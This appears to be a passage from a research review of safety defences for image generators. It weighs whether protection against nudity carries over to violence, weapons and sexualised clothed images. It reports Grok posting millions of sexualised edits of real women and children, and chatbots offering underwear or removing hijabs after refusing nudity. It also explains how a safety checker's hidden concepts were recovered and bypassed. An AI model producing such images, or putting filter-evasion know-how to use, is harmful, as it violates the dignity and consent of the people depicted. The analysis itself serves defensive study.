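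The sexual suffix apparently doesn't just make the model ignore its prompts. With a sexual suffix trained at the same settings, ordinary images scored 26.33 for how well they matched their prompts, against 26.52 with no defence. But without a control on violent prompts, such as a suffix with no safety training or the words "fully dressed person, safe for work" typed after each prompt, it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 30 to 15 per cent depends on anything the suffix learned from pornography.

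Overlap between the categories is another possible cause. The detector appears to count an image as unsafe if it falls into any unsafe class, so a bloody picture that also contains nudity might count only because of the nudity. A sexual suffix could then lower the violence score without reducing the violence in the images. The SafeGen result is evidence against this if its figure for violent prompts does come from the official weights, because SafeGen removed nearly all the nudity and the score did not change.

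### Four suffixes against self-harm

In PromptGuard's final version, the four suffixes together lower the unsafe ratio to 1.5 per cent for sexual prompts, 5.17 for violent, 12.17 for political and 4.5 for disturbing. For sexual, violent and disturbing prompts, this is far better than the matching suffix alone in the matrix. Political prompts barely benefit, with a ratio of 12.17 per cent against 12.5 for the political suffix alone. This is expected from the matrix, where the other three suffixes do little for political content.

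The team then tested self-harm prompts, a category with no suffix of its own. The undefended model produced unsafe images 44.5 per cent of the time. The four original suffixes reduced this to 14.5 per cent. A new suffix trained on self-harm reduced it only to 23.5 per cent by itself, and all five together reduced it to 10.3 per cent. The four original suffixes therefore lowered the rate by 30 percentage points, which is 143 per cent of the 21-point reduction from the dedicated suffix.

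This is a good result for PromptGuard as a product, but it gives little support to the idea that a pornography defence protects against self-harm. Yuan and colleagues treat self-harm as a form of violence, citing the World Health Organization, so one of the four suffixes came from a closely related category. The comparison is also between four suffixes and one. The relevant test would have used the sexual suffix alone, and the team reports no figure for that.

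The evidence in *PromptSafe* has the same limitation, because it also trains one embedding per category and uses all four together. Its training uses only text. A language model rewrites each unsafe prompt into a safe one, and training pulls the image model's predictions for the unsafe prompt towards those for the rewrite. A separate network estimates how toxic a user's prompt is and weakens the defence for harmless requests. The unsafe ratio is about 2 per cent for sexual and disturbing prompts, 1 per cent for violent prompts and 4.5 per cent for political ones.

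The PromptSafe team also tested five I2P categories that they describe as unseen: self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment. The undefended model produced unsafe images for 14.5 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4.5 per cent for PromptGuard and 2 per cent for PromptSafe. At least two of these categories overlap with the training categories, however. Shocking pictures are similar to disturbing ones, and the four-category scheme that PromptSafe shares with PromptGuard puts hateful symbols under "political". The result shows that a defence trained on several categories also works on closely related ones. It can't show how much the training on sexual content contributed, because the team doesn't report how each embedding performs alone on the other categories.

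### From violence to weapons

The PromptGuard matrix is the best evidence here that training on sexual images also protects against another kind of content. It is only indirect evidence about weapons, because its violent prompts mix weapons with gore.

The unsafe ratio on those prompts could have fallen without any protection against weapons. If half of the unsafe images from violent prompts showed weapons and the other half showed gore, a suffix that removed all the gore and none of the weapons would lower the ratio from 30 to 15 per cent, which is the fall the team observed. The true split is probably less extreme, but nothing in the matrix rules this one out. If the detector classifies some pictures of guns as safe, they are missing from both percentages.

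The sexual suffix's training is a further reason for doubt. The safe pictures used in training showed fully dressed people, so the suffix learned to steer the model towards fully dressed people. This might well discourage images of mutilated bodies, which are often partly naked, but it may not discourage an image of a man in a suit aiming a pistol at the viewer, because he is already fully dressed.

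## Why does protection carry over between some categories and not others?

PromptGuard's sexual suffix halves the number of violent images, but it is hard to tell why because the suffix is a learned embedding, and nobody can read what it contains. Safety guidance is easier to investigate because a researcher can switch it to another category by changing a phrase, with no training, and can calculate the correction it makes at every step. In most tests, guidance away from sexual content prevents a third to a half of violent images, while guidance away from violence does little against nudity. Protection most likely carries over because the model represents the categories as partly overlapping directions. Overlap alone doesn't explain why sexual-content guidance reduces violence much more than violence guidance reduces nudity, and some of the apparent transfer may be a general change in the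 pictures.

### What the guidance subtracts

In the guidance formula of Schramowski and colleagues, the difference ε(S) − ε(no prompt) acts as an arrow pointing towards the unsafe content that the text S names. The factor μ sets how much of the arrow to subtract, separately for each number in the latent:

μ = min(1, k × |ε(prompt) − ε(S)|) where ε(prompt) − ε(S) < λ, and 0 elsewhere

Here k is the strength of the correction and λ is a threshold. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the text describes a cap at 1.)

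At the medium setting, k is 1,000, λ is 0.01 and the first ten steps go uncorrected, so the composition can form. At the maximum setting, k is 5,000, λ is 1 and correction starts at once. Nearly every number in the latent then passes the threshold with a μ of 1, and apart from its momentum term the guidance formula shrinks to

noise to remove ≈ ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(S)]

At this setting, the method subtracts the whole arrow, whether or not the picture was moving in that direction. Schramowski and colleagues warn that this setting probably departs from their aim of changing pictures as little as possible.

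### Guidance for the wrong category

Xiang, Hong and colleagues used the maximum setting in *When Safety Collides*. They took 500 sexual and 500 violence prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a prompt set written for video generators, and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different guidance texts. They counted unsafe images with NudeNet for the sexual prompts and with Q16, a detector trained on people's moral ratings of pictures, for the violence prompts. The table also shows the share of protection retained, calculated from their figures.

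| Guidance away from | Sexual prompts: unsafe images | Share retained | Violence prompts: unsafe images | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 100% | 26.4% | 57% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 12% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Hate | 72.4% | −8% | 34.6% | 39% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 4% | 18.6% | 73% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 96% | 20.4% | 70% |
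| All categories | 48.8% | 29% | 13.6% | 84% |

Sexual guidance retains 57 per cent of the available protection against violence, but violence guidance retains only 12 per cent of the protection against nudity. The bottom row is more worrying for anyone who runs such a system, because almost half of the images from sexual prompts are still unsafe even though the text for all categories includes the sexual terms.

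Xiang and colleagues also conclude that the wrong guidance can make matters worse, because hate guidance raised the figure for sexual content from 67.2 to 72.4 per cent. Hate guidance clearly fails to stop nudity, but it may not increase it. With a longer list of hate terms the figure was 67.4 per cent, and on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, hate guidance lowered the figure slightly.

The team repeated the test with other keyword lists, with Stable Diffusion 3, and with a different defence, which Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SAFREE* and which edits the prompt's embeddings. The shares retained were as follows:

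| Test | Sexual guidance on violence prompts | Violence guidance on sexual prompts | All categories on sexual prompts | All categories on violence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 terms | 57% | 12% | 29% | 84% |
| Seven category names only | 44% | 62% | 44% | 95% |
| 42 detailed terms | 60% | 14% | 64% | 83% |
| SAFREE | 59% | −5% | 12% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 62% | 25% | 76% | 96% |

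Protection from sexual guidance against violence is fairly stable, at 44 to 62 per cent. Protection in the other direction varies wildly, and with bare category names it is the larger of the two. The lopsidedness is therefore common but depends on the wording. (The 83 per cent deserves some suspicion, because the violence figures for combined categories are identical under the 20-term and 42-term lists, which may be a copying error.)

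Wording may also explain why guidance against illegal activity works so well on violence prompts. The 42-term list appears to give each of the seven categories six terms in turn, which puts "weapons" under illegal activity. The violence terms are "violence, assault, murder, blood, brutality, cruelty". Guidance against illegal activity retained 71 per cent of the protection against violence with this list, compared with 45 per cent when it used only the words "illegal activity". Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from including "weapons" among the illegal activity terms.

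### Directions that miss or cancel

Xiang and colleagues give a geometric explanation in which each category has its own arrow. Subtracting the wrong arrow may leave the unsafe content untouched or even push the picture towards it, which they call "directional inconsistency". When arrows in a combined guidance text partly cancel, they call the resulting loss "directional attenuation".

If the arrows for two categories have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, subtracting one moves the picture half a unit towards the other category, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. If a defence uses the average of the two arrows instead, that average has length ½ and lies at 60 degrees to each. Its strength along either original arrow is ½ × cos 60° = ¼, so the combined defence keeps a quarter of the protection that each would give alone. If the arrows were 60 degrees apart, subtracting one would give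 half the protection against the other category, and the average would keep three quarters.

To measure the cancellation, Xiang and colleagues define a retention ratio for each category:

retention = (G · g) ÷ (|G| × |g|)

The ratio is the cosine of the angle between G, the arrow for the combined text, and g, the category's own arrow. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they are opposed. In the 120-degree example it is ½, although only a quarter of the strength remains, because dividing by the length of G removes the effect of G being shorter. On sexual prompts, the team found a notably low ratio for the sexual category, which fits its weak protection under the combined text.

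Many of the plotted arrows seem to point in opposite directions. The plots use principal component analysis to reduce thousands of dimensions to three, and this method normally subtracts the average arrow first. Arrows that all point in broadly the same direction can then look opposed, so the plots are weaker evidence than the image counts.

Other research supports the idea that protection depends on how close a concept is to the erased one. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that edited models stopped drawing the erased concept and its near neighbours but still drew its more distant variants. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports marked unintended damage to similar concepts, particularly those the model entangles with the target.

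Simple geometry doesn't easily explain why the protection is lopsided, though. The angle between two arrows is the same from either side, so arrows of equal length should give equal protection in both directions. If unsafe images fell in proportion to the push, shares of 57 and 12 per cent would require an angle of about 75 degrees and a sexual arrow about twice as long as the violence arrow. Real unsafe ratios are unlikely to follow the push so exactly, but measuring the arrows' lengths would be a useful check.

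The text encoder also reads the whole list as one text, so real guidance doesn't average separate arrows. Going from "hate and sexual content" to all categories raised the sexual figure from 5.8 to 48.8 per cent with the original terms, but lowered it from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent with the 42 terms. The balance of the list probably matters too. Only a few of the original 20 terms are sexual, while many concern cruelty or injury, which would explain why violence loses so little protection in the mixture.

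### The same pattern in the prompt's embeddings

SAFREE acts before the denoising network receives the prompt. Yoon and colleagues put the embeddings of the unsafe phrases side by side as the columns of a matrix C. The weighted sums of these columns make up a subspace, and the matrix

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any embedding p onto it. What remains, (I − P)p, has no component that the unsafe phrases could express.

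The method finds the words that need this treatment by leaving out each word in turn, averaging the embeddings of the others and measuring how far the average lies from the unsafe subspace. For example, it replaces "naked" with its projected version if the average without that word lies over 1 per cent farther from the subspace than the average without a typical word. A second projection keeps the replacement within the range of the prompt's own embeddings, so the sentence stays coherent. The method uses the edited prompt for five to nine denoising steps, depending on how much the projection changed it, and a last stage adjusts the coarse features of the latent.

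SAFREE retained 59 per cent of its protection when applied to violence instead of sexual content, close to the 57 per cent for guidance in latent space. The two defences intervene at different points, so an overlap in how the model represents sexual and violent words is a more likely explanation than a peculiarity of subtracting noise.

The unsafe ratio on sexual prompts was 32.6 per cent with the sexual subspace and 63 per cent with the subspace for all categories. Word selection is a likelier cause here than cancellation, because the combined subspace contains the sexual one and the first projection therefore removes at least as much sexual meaning as before. A larger subspace lies closer to every word, so an explicit word may no longer stand out by the required 1 per cent. Counting the words replaced under each list would test this.

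### Following one category at a time

Xiang and colleagues address this by using only one category at each step. They calculate an arrow from each category's keywords and compare it with the prompt's own arrow, ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt). They then apply ordinary safety guidance for the category whose arrow has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's. The chosen category can change as the picture develops. For SAFREE, they choose the category whose subspace accounts for the largest share of the prompt.

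On T2VSafetyBench, this lowered the unsafe ratio from 25.2 to 9.8 per cent, the largest reduction across the four test sets. On I2P the reduction was only 2.5 percentage points. Scores on harmless prompts hardly changed, but the time per image rose from 4 to about 10 seconds with seven categories.

These gains show that a combined text can be a poor defence, but two thirds of the 15.4-point improvement could have come from better wording alone, without resolving conflicts. With synonyms in place of the keywords, ordinary guidance already reached 14.8 per cent, and the remedy lowered this only to 10.6 per cent.

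Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose one category per prompt before generation began. This gave 12.3 per cent on T2VSafetyBench, nearly as good as the remedy, but did worse than the ordinary combined text on another test set. They attribute the shortfall to misclassified prompts and the inability to switch category midway through generation. Using their own cosine rule to fix the category at the first step would show how much switching matters.

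The remedy works by avoiding mismatched guidance, so its success tells us little about why sexual guidance reduces violence in the first place.

### Violence takes more forms than nudity

A single direction may not capture a category as broad as violence. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that such categories take several visual forms. In their example images for violence, SAFREE and another recent method suppress bloodshed but leave gunfights and riots.

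To look for the modes, the method generates pictures from 400 pairs of prompts per category. The two prompts in each pair are as similar as possible, except that one includes the unsafe concept. An image encoder turns the pictures into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm sorts the differences between the paired embeddings into 16 groups, each with a "prototype" at its centre. The method then searches for a text embedding that matches each prototype. When a user enters a prompt, the method finds the nearest prototype and, if it is close enough, steers away from only that prototype.

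Increasing the number of prototypes from one to 16 gradually reduced detections of both sexual and shocking content. Pictures also matched their prompts less well at 16, so damage to the model could explain part of that reduction. But with 32 or more prototypes, the match largely recovered while detections stayed low, which favours the idea that the categories have several modes.

Protection could be lopsided because violence prompts cover a wider range of images than nudity does. NudeNet counts exposed bodies, a fairly narrow target that guidance away from violence can easily miss. Guidance away from sexual content, like PromptGuard's sexual suffix, might affect images of injured bodies but not guns. It would then give partial protection against violence, while guidance away from violence would give little protection against nudity. The 57 per cent would also be a poor forecast for weapons.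 This explanation does not account for why the lopsidedness reversed with bare category names, and confirming it would require a separate count for each kind of violence.

Cai and colleagues list the vocabulary items closest to each prototype, which gives a rough idea of what the model groups together. For violence, these include "riots", "robber", "policeman", "muaythai" and "gore", but no word for any weapon. Three of the 16 sexual prototypes concern lingerie and swimwear. The lists are only suggestive, because the similarities between the items and the prototypes are low and the team dismisses one prototype as noise.

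### Categories that occur together

Protection could also carry over because a single prompt can describe both nudity and violence, even if the model represents the two concepts separately. Some I2P prompts belong to more than one category. Schramowski and colleagues found duplicates under different search terms and allowed a prompt to have several labels. Cai and colleagues pooled their prototypes because of this overlap.

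This could plausibly explain some of PromptGuard's results, since its violent prompts came from I2P. It is a less convincing explanation for the 57 per cent in *When Safety Collides*. T2VSafetyBench has separate categories for pornography and violence, and Xiang and colleagues scored the violence prompts with Q16 alone. Q16 performs poorly on explicit nudity because its training pictures contained hardly any, so removing a naked body from a violent scene should not lower the score much by itself.

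A model can also link ideas that occur together in its training data, so a prompt that mentions only one can produce both. Schramowski and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "japanese body" and got nudity in over 75 per cent of the images, compared with an average of 35 per cent across 50 countries. They found the same association in the training data. Cai and colleagues found something similar for "shocking" content, whose prototypes include sunbathing and bedroom scenes as well as gore. Their sexual and violence lists share no vocabulary, but both include combat sports, with shirtless wrestlers in one and Muay Thai in the other. Learned associations like these could give two categories overlapping directions, so they support the geometric explanation.

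### Damage that looks like protection

A defence may reduce violent images only because it makes the model worse at drawing what people ask for. The ESD-style edit badly damaged Z-Image's ability to follow prompts. When Zheng and colleagues applied this kind of edit to ten everyday things, including bananas, candles and umbrellas, the GenEval score again fell sharply, from 61 to 15. That model would probably have drawn few weapons in a test too, although it hadn't been trained to avoid anything dangerous. When the edit targeted sexual content alone, GenEval fell only to 54, so damage on this scale is a bigger concern for joint training than for a defence against pornography alone.

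The evidence on how safety guidance affects harmless prompts is mixed. Yoon and colleagues found that the maximum setting lowered the CLIP score for text match from 31.3 to 28.5, and lowered a score based on questions about each image's content from 0.803 to 0.720. Schramowski and colleagues saw almost no change in their own measure of text match, and users in their study rated the guided image at least as good as the original in about 64 per cent of judgements. The researchers suspect that users liked the more positive content, such as happy pets.

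That shift in mood matters because Q16 learned from moral ratings. Guidance could lower a picture's Q16 score by making it more cheerful, without specifically targeting violence. The figures in *When Safety Collides* are consistent with this. All three kinds of mismatched guidance cut the unsafe ratio on violence prompts by at least a third. Hate guidance lowered it from 52.8 to 34.6 per cent, and sexual guidance did only 8 points better. If hate guidance worked entirely through a general change in the pictures, the effect specific to sexual guidance would be 18 per cent of the available protection instead of 57. The 18 per cent figure is probably too low, because hate and violence are related.

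General damage to images at the maximum setting can't explain the results on sexual prompts, because it would have reduced nudity under every guidance text. Sexual guidance left 3 per cent of those images unsafe, but the same three kinds of mismatched guidance, with violence guidance in place of sexual, left between 59 and 72 per cent unsafe.

Damage to a particular subject, such as people, could still have little effect on the average score for harmless prompts if most of them show other things, such as benches, horses and street signs. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which concerns video generators, describes nudity as so entangled with human structure that suppressing it can degrade how people are rendered in general. Violent scenes usually contain people, so distorted figures could be mistaken for protection against violence.

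*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) checks this more directly by erasing one of 13 concepts, then generating ten images for each of the other 12 to see whether the model can still draw them. Some methods interfered with unrelated subjects. For example, erasing Van Gogh's style affected pictures of churches. A comparable check for safety guidance would use harmless pictures of people, and would also run the violence prompts while steering away from something irrelevant, such as bicycles. Xiang and colleagues report scores on harmless prompts only for guidance that covers all categories. If steering away from bicycles also reduced the violence figure to about 35 per cent, most of the apparent transfer from sexual guidance would not depend on the guidance being about sex.

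## Does blocking nudity also block sexualised images without nudity?

Defences against pornography do not reliably block sexualised images of clothed people, even though these are much closer to pornography than images of guns are. Some defences turn a request for a nude into a picture of someone in a bikini, and in October 2026 a commercial chatbot that refused to undress a woman offered to put her in underwear instead. It is hard to say how often defences fail this way, because most studies score them by counting exposed body parts. Li and colleagues tested PATRONUS on "sexy" pictures, but apparently only after retraining it on such pictures.

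### What a nudity detector counts

NudeNet gives each body part it finds a label and a confidence score. Researchers decide which labels count as unsafe and how high the score has to be. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nine labels: exposed female genitals, male genitals, female breasts, male breasts, buttocks, anus, belly, feet and armpits. An image counts as nudity if any of these scores above 50 per cent.

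None of the nine labels covers pose, facial expression, camera angle or see-through fabric. An image of a woman posed to arouse in a clinging evening dress may therefore trigger no label, while an image of a barefoot man reading a newspaper counts as nudity.

The share of images counted as nudity depends heavily on the choice of labels. On one set of 89 prompts, 98 per cent of the images from undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 counted as nudity under the nine labels. Schramowski and colleagues' narrower rule counts only exposed genitalia. NudeNet made 14 such detections, so at most 16 per cent of the same images would have been unsafe under that rule.

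### Fewer breasts, but not as many fewer bellies

The 89 prompts are "visual synonyms", which describe something harmless that looks like something forbidden. Huang and colleagues had a language model find the unsafe words in a prompt and replace them with innocent words for things that look similar, such as "watermelon juice" for "blood". The prompts therefore test whether a defence works when the wording reveals little of the forbidden content.

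NudeNet made 252 detections in the undefended model's images, and 130 of them were bellies, feet or armpits. SAFREE, the defence that edits the prompt's embeddings, cut detections of the other six labels by 78 per cent, from 122 to 27, but cut detections of bellies, feet and armpits by only 61 per cent, from 130 to 51. The table shows the same calculation for other defences, and for sexual prompts from I2P.

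| Defence | Visual synonyms: fall in the six more explicit labels | Visual synonyms: fall in belly, feet and armpits | I2P: fall in the six more explicit labels | I2P: fall in belly, feet and armpits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 78% | 61% | 86% | 69% |
| Safety guidance, strong setting | 80% | 58% | 73% | 43% |
| ESD | 45% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| SafeGen | 80% | 85% | 69% | 71% |
| AEGIS | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

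SAFREE and safety guidance both remove the more explicit body parts more thoroughly than the milder ones, including on the two sets of adversarial prompts that the team tested. On one set, MMA-Diffusion, strong safety guidance reduced detections of the six explicit labels by 14 per cent, while detections of bellies, feet and armpits rose from 678 to 849.

Both defences steer the model towards a different picture of the same scene. The new picture can show a person in a bikini, which covers the breasts but leaves the belly and armpits bare. Schramowski and colleagues saw this at their medium setting. SafeGen instead blurs people with a mosaic, and a detector may have trouble finding a belly in a blurred picture. That would explain why SafeGen shows no such gap, though nobody has checked this explanation against the images.

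AEGIS, the team's own defence, leaves almost no bare skin of any kind. It works on a small set of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, that respond strongly when the model draws something unsafe. At each step it compares a head's output v with the output a that the same head gives for "A photo of a nude person", and pushes v away from it:

new output = v − α × ω × |v| × (a ÷ |a|), with ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) ÷ β))

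For nudity, α is 6 and β is 0.01, so a head that leans even slightly towards the nude photograph gets the full push, which is six times as long as the head's output. A push that strong could easily block images of people in bikinis as well as nudes.

These figures suggest that defences leave sexualised images behind, but they don't prove it. A visible belly doesn't make an image sexualised, and the table counts one the same way in a lingerie pose as in a beach holiday photo. The table also counts body parts rather than pictures, so a single nude can add a breast, a belly and two armpits to the totals.

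With SAFREE, 44 per cent of the visual-synonym images still counted as nudity, which is 39 images if the team made one per prompt, as the percentages suggest. The six more explicit labels account for only 27 detections, and so for at most 27 of those images. NudeNet must have flagged the other 12 or more only for a belly, feet or armpits. For strong safety guidance, the same calculation gives at least 24 out of 49 images. Up to half of what the paper reports as nudity, and possibly more, may therefore be people with some clothes on. Human judges would need to decide whether those people are sexualised, which would take an afternoon.

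### Three million images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the largest real-world case. In late December 2025, Musk announced that users of the social network X could have Grok edit any posted picture with one click. Many asked it to remove the clothes from women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

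*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives the best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised. It uses a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier judged 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, to be sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000. Staff checked the ages by hand.

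The definition of "sexualised" is broad, covering photorealistic images of a person in sexual positions, angles or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of any person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". An ordinary holiday photograph in a swimsuit would count. The organisation's listed examples are more revealing, and include people in transparent bikinis and women wearing only dental floss or cling film.

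Because the sample is so large, chance has little effect on the main figure. Classifier error has more, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution for that reason. The organisation reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for its classifier. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are truly sexualised with the share of sexualised images that get flagged. The true number would be about 3 million if the mistakes balanced out, about 2.7 million if they were all false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

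According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the New York Times made a separate, lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 41 per cent of the images it counted. This estimate leaves out men and covers a shorter period, so the two estimates may not conflict.

SpaceDaily reported that xAI responded to the news agency AFP's questions about the Center's findings with an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". X had already restricted the feature to paying users. In mid-January, before the estimate came out, it announced that it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also said it would block images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever they are illegal. X did not dispute that the images existed, and its new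 rule went well beyond nudity.

The 3 million figure counts swimwear and sexual acts together, so it can't be used to work out how many of the images would have passed a nudity filter. A smaller test by Reuters is more informative. In the second of two rounds, reporters sent Grok 43 prompts, and 29 of them produced sexualised images. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced none. All 29 were therefore images that most people would call sexualised but that a nudity rule would not forbid. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts, so a product's makers can block many such images if they choose to.

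Reuters notes that full nudity and explicit acts could fall under laws such as the Take It Down Act in the United States, which suggests that a company worried mainly about liability would concentrate on blocking those. Commentary on the case often blurs the distinction between sexualised images and illegal ones. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and its definition includes children in swimwear, so some of the images may fall outside the legal category.

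### The hijab and the dress

Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Guardian asked four chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits of women. ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab on request but refused to remove a dress. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, but when the testers asked it to make the woman look more "western", it produced a new picture of her without one. Claude, which has no image tools, replied that it would not remove a hijab even if it had them.

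The chatbots' explanations suggest that they drew the line at exposed skin. ChatGPT said that taking off a hijab "changes a head covering", while taking off a dress "would expose the person's body". Grok called removing the hijab a fairly straightforward change of clothing or hair, but for the dress it offered a "less explicit version", such as underwear or "a partial reveal". The user had not asked for underwear, so this is the clearest sign in the test that a chatbot can refuse nudity and still offer to sexualise the person.

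A chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of how the safeguard works, because a language model can give a plausible reason regardless of the real cause. The pattern of refusals is better evidence, but it comes from only a handful of requests. Gemini's first refusal cited the consent of real people and did not mention skin, so the three image tools may not share one rule.

Hijab removal may have causes other than a policy about nudity. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* reports a test in which photographs of women in hijabs were given to 25 paid image and headshot services. 22 of the services replaced the hijab completely with AI-generated hair. If image models tend to draw women with uncovered hair anyway, a nudity filter would not block those images.

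### Grading instead of sorting

A yes-or-no nudity check can't distinguish lingerie from other clothing. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead grades each prompt for sexual content from 0 to 5. Level 2 includes ordinary swimwear and requests for someone "sexy". Level 3 includes lingerie, see-through fabric and strongly suggestive poses. Level 4 is nearly explicit, and level 5 is full nudity or sexual acts.

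A small classifier predicts the prompt's level from the embeddings the image model has already computed. Prompts up to level 2 go through unchanged. From level 3, the system edits the embeddings, and it blocks the request above a threshold that differs between image models. A second classifier checks a rough preview of the image about halfway through denoising and can stop the process at that point.

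The editing step adapts SAFREE, which either replaces a suspicious word or leaves it alone. InGuard blends the two versions:

new embedding = (1 − γ) × original + γ × projected, with γ = sigmoid[(r − 1 − α) ÷ τ]

Here r measures how much a word stands out as unsafe compared with the rest of the prompt, α sets the threshold and τ sets how gradual the change is. A word exactly at the threshold gets an even mixture. Wang and colleagues report that this method made 30 to 68 per cent of unsafe images safe, depending on the image model, while SAFREE made 21 to 58 per cent safe.

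A request for lingerie triggers the editing, but a sexualised picture without nudity still counts as safe. The team grades finished pictures on a separate scale from the prompts, where 1 is "overly sexual or strongly suggestive but without explicit exposure" and 2 is pornographic. Only a 2 counts as unsafe, so a defence that changes a nude into a woman posing in lingerie counts as a success. The 13 sexual terms that the editing step steers away from all concern nudity, pornography or sex acts. When someone requests lingerie, the editing therefore pushes the picture away from nudity that it may never have contained.

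InGuard's headline safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8 per cent therefore does not show whether it blocks clothed sexualised images. Neither does its measure of harm to innocent users, which covers only requests where both the prompt and the image generated without protection are safe. For example, if a lingerie prompt would produce a lingerie picture, the system gets the same score whether it releases or blocks the picture. Both outcomes count as safe, and blocking does not count as over-blocking because the prompt was risky.

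The team could use its existing labels to measure sexualised imagery directly, by reporting how many images receive a 1 with and without the defence. The Grok study also suggests that detection is feasible, since a classifier can evidently follow a rule about swimwear and underwear quite well, but it is harder to decide whether that is the right rule.

### The cost of a stricter line

A good reason to block only nudity is that a rule that also covered revealing clothes would block swimwear catalogues, dance photography, many holiday photos and much classical painting. Even a nudity-only rule could block a life drawing or a breast surgery diagram, because any picture showing genitals or nipples counts as pornographic on InGuard's image scale.

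Filters block harmless requests at a noticeable rate. The InGuard benchmark includes harmless prompts that come close to a forbidden category, where false alarms are most likely. A conventional pair of filters, one for prompts and one for images, blocked 9.3 to 10.6 per cent of harmless requests, while InGuard blocked or altered 2.6 to 4.5 per cent. These figures also cover gore and cartoon characters, so the rate for sexual content alone could be higher or lower.

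Huang and colleagues ran a more targeted test, using prompts for harmless things that look like nudity, such as a headless shop mannequin in beige shapewear. The undefended model's pictures scored 33.1 for how well they matched these prompts. Three defences that were strong against nudity, AdvUnlearn, Receler and CAD, scored between 30.7 and 31.4, which suggests that they damaged some of the harmless pictures. SafeGen and AEGIS scored higher than the undefended model, at 34.0 and 35.3. There were only five prompts, so these differences may be mostly noise. None of the prompts required a picture of a real person in a swimsuit.

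Suggestiveness is also more a matter of opinion than nudity. People can usually tell from a photograph whether a breast is exposed, but they may disagree about whether a woman in gym clothes is "strongly suggestive". A classifier trained on their answers will learn their prejudices too, and may flag ordinary pictures of women more often than pictures of men in equally little clothing. Anyone proposing such a filter should publish its error rates for women and men on matched pictures.

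Much of the harm in the Grok case came from what users did to real people. A bikini picture of a consenting model is different even if every pixel is the same, and no image detector can identify consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could not judge it either, because it had the finished images without the prompts or the original photographs. An editing service has both, so it can refuse a request to put a clothed woman in a transparent bikini without blocking swimwear in general. The rival chatbots in the Reuters test typically responded with warnings about consent. A rule based on consent could prevent users from removing a woman's hijab as well as her dress, although Gemini applied such a rule at first and stopped when the testers changed a few words.

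## Do safety filters recognise weapons and violence as well as nudity?

Safety filters usually recognise nudity more reliably than violence, and the main tests of filters have no separate score for weapons. In a 2023 competition, a set of proprietary image classifiers caught 99.5 per cent of sexual images but only 58.8 per cent of violent ones. Researchers use classifiers like these to measure how well defences work, so a classifier that misses violent images makes a defence seem to prevent more of them than it does.

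### A checker with 17 sexual concepts

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion examines each finished image. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and texts into embeddings, so that a picture of a dog lands near the word "dog". Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code that the checker compares the image's embedding with 17 fixed ones. It blacks out the image if, for any concept i,

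cos(image, concept i) > threshold i

The thresholds are between 0.18 and 0.22. Three other embeddings represent children, and the thresholds are 0.01 lower for an image close to any of them.

The checker's makers published the 17 embeddings as numbers, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran long lists of words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for matches. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and found the other two in a list they learned of later. All 17 concern nudity or sex, among them "nude", "porn" and "explicit content". The team also asked for violent images, of a person being killed, and the checker let them through, although the team tried only a few prompts and did not measure a rate.

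Adding "gun" to the checker's 17 concepts would be easy, but it might not work well. An embedding summarises the whole picture, so harmless detail dilutes the unsafe part. When researchers asked for a naked man on a billboard above a street, the explicit result got past the checker about half the time. A pistol often takes up even less of a picture than a billboard.

### How Q16 differs

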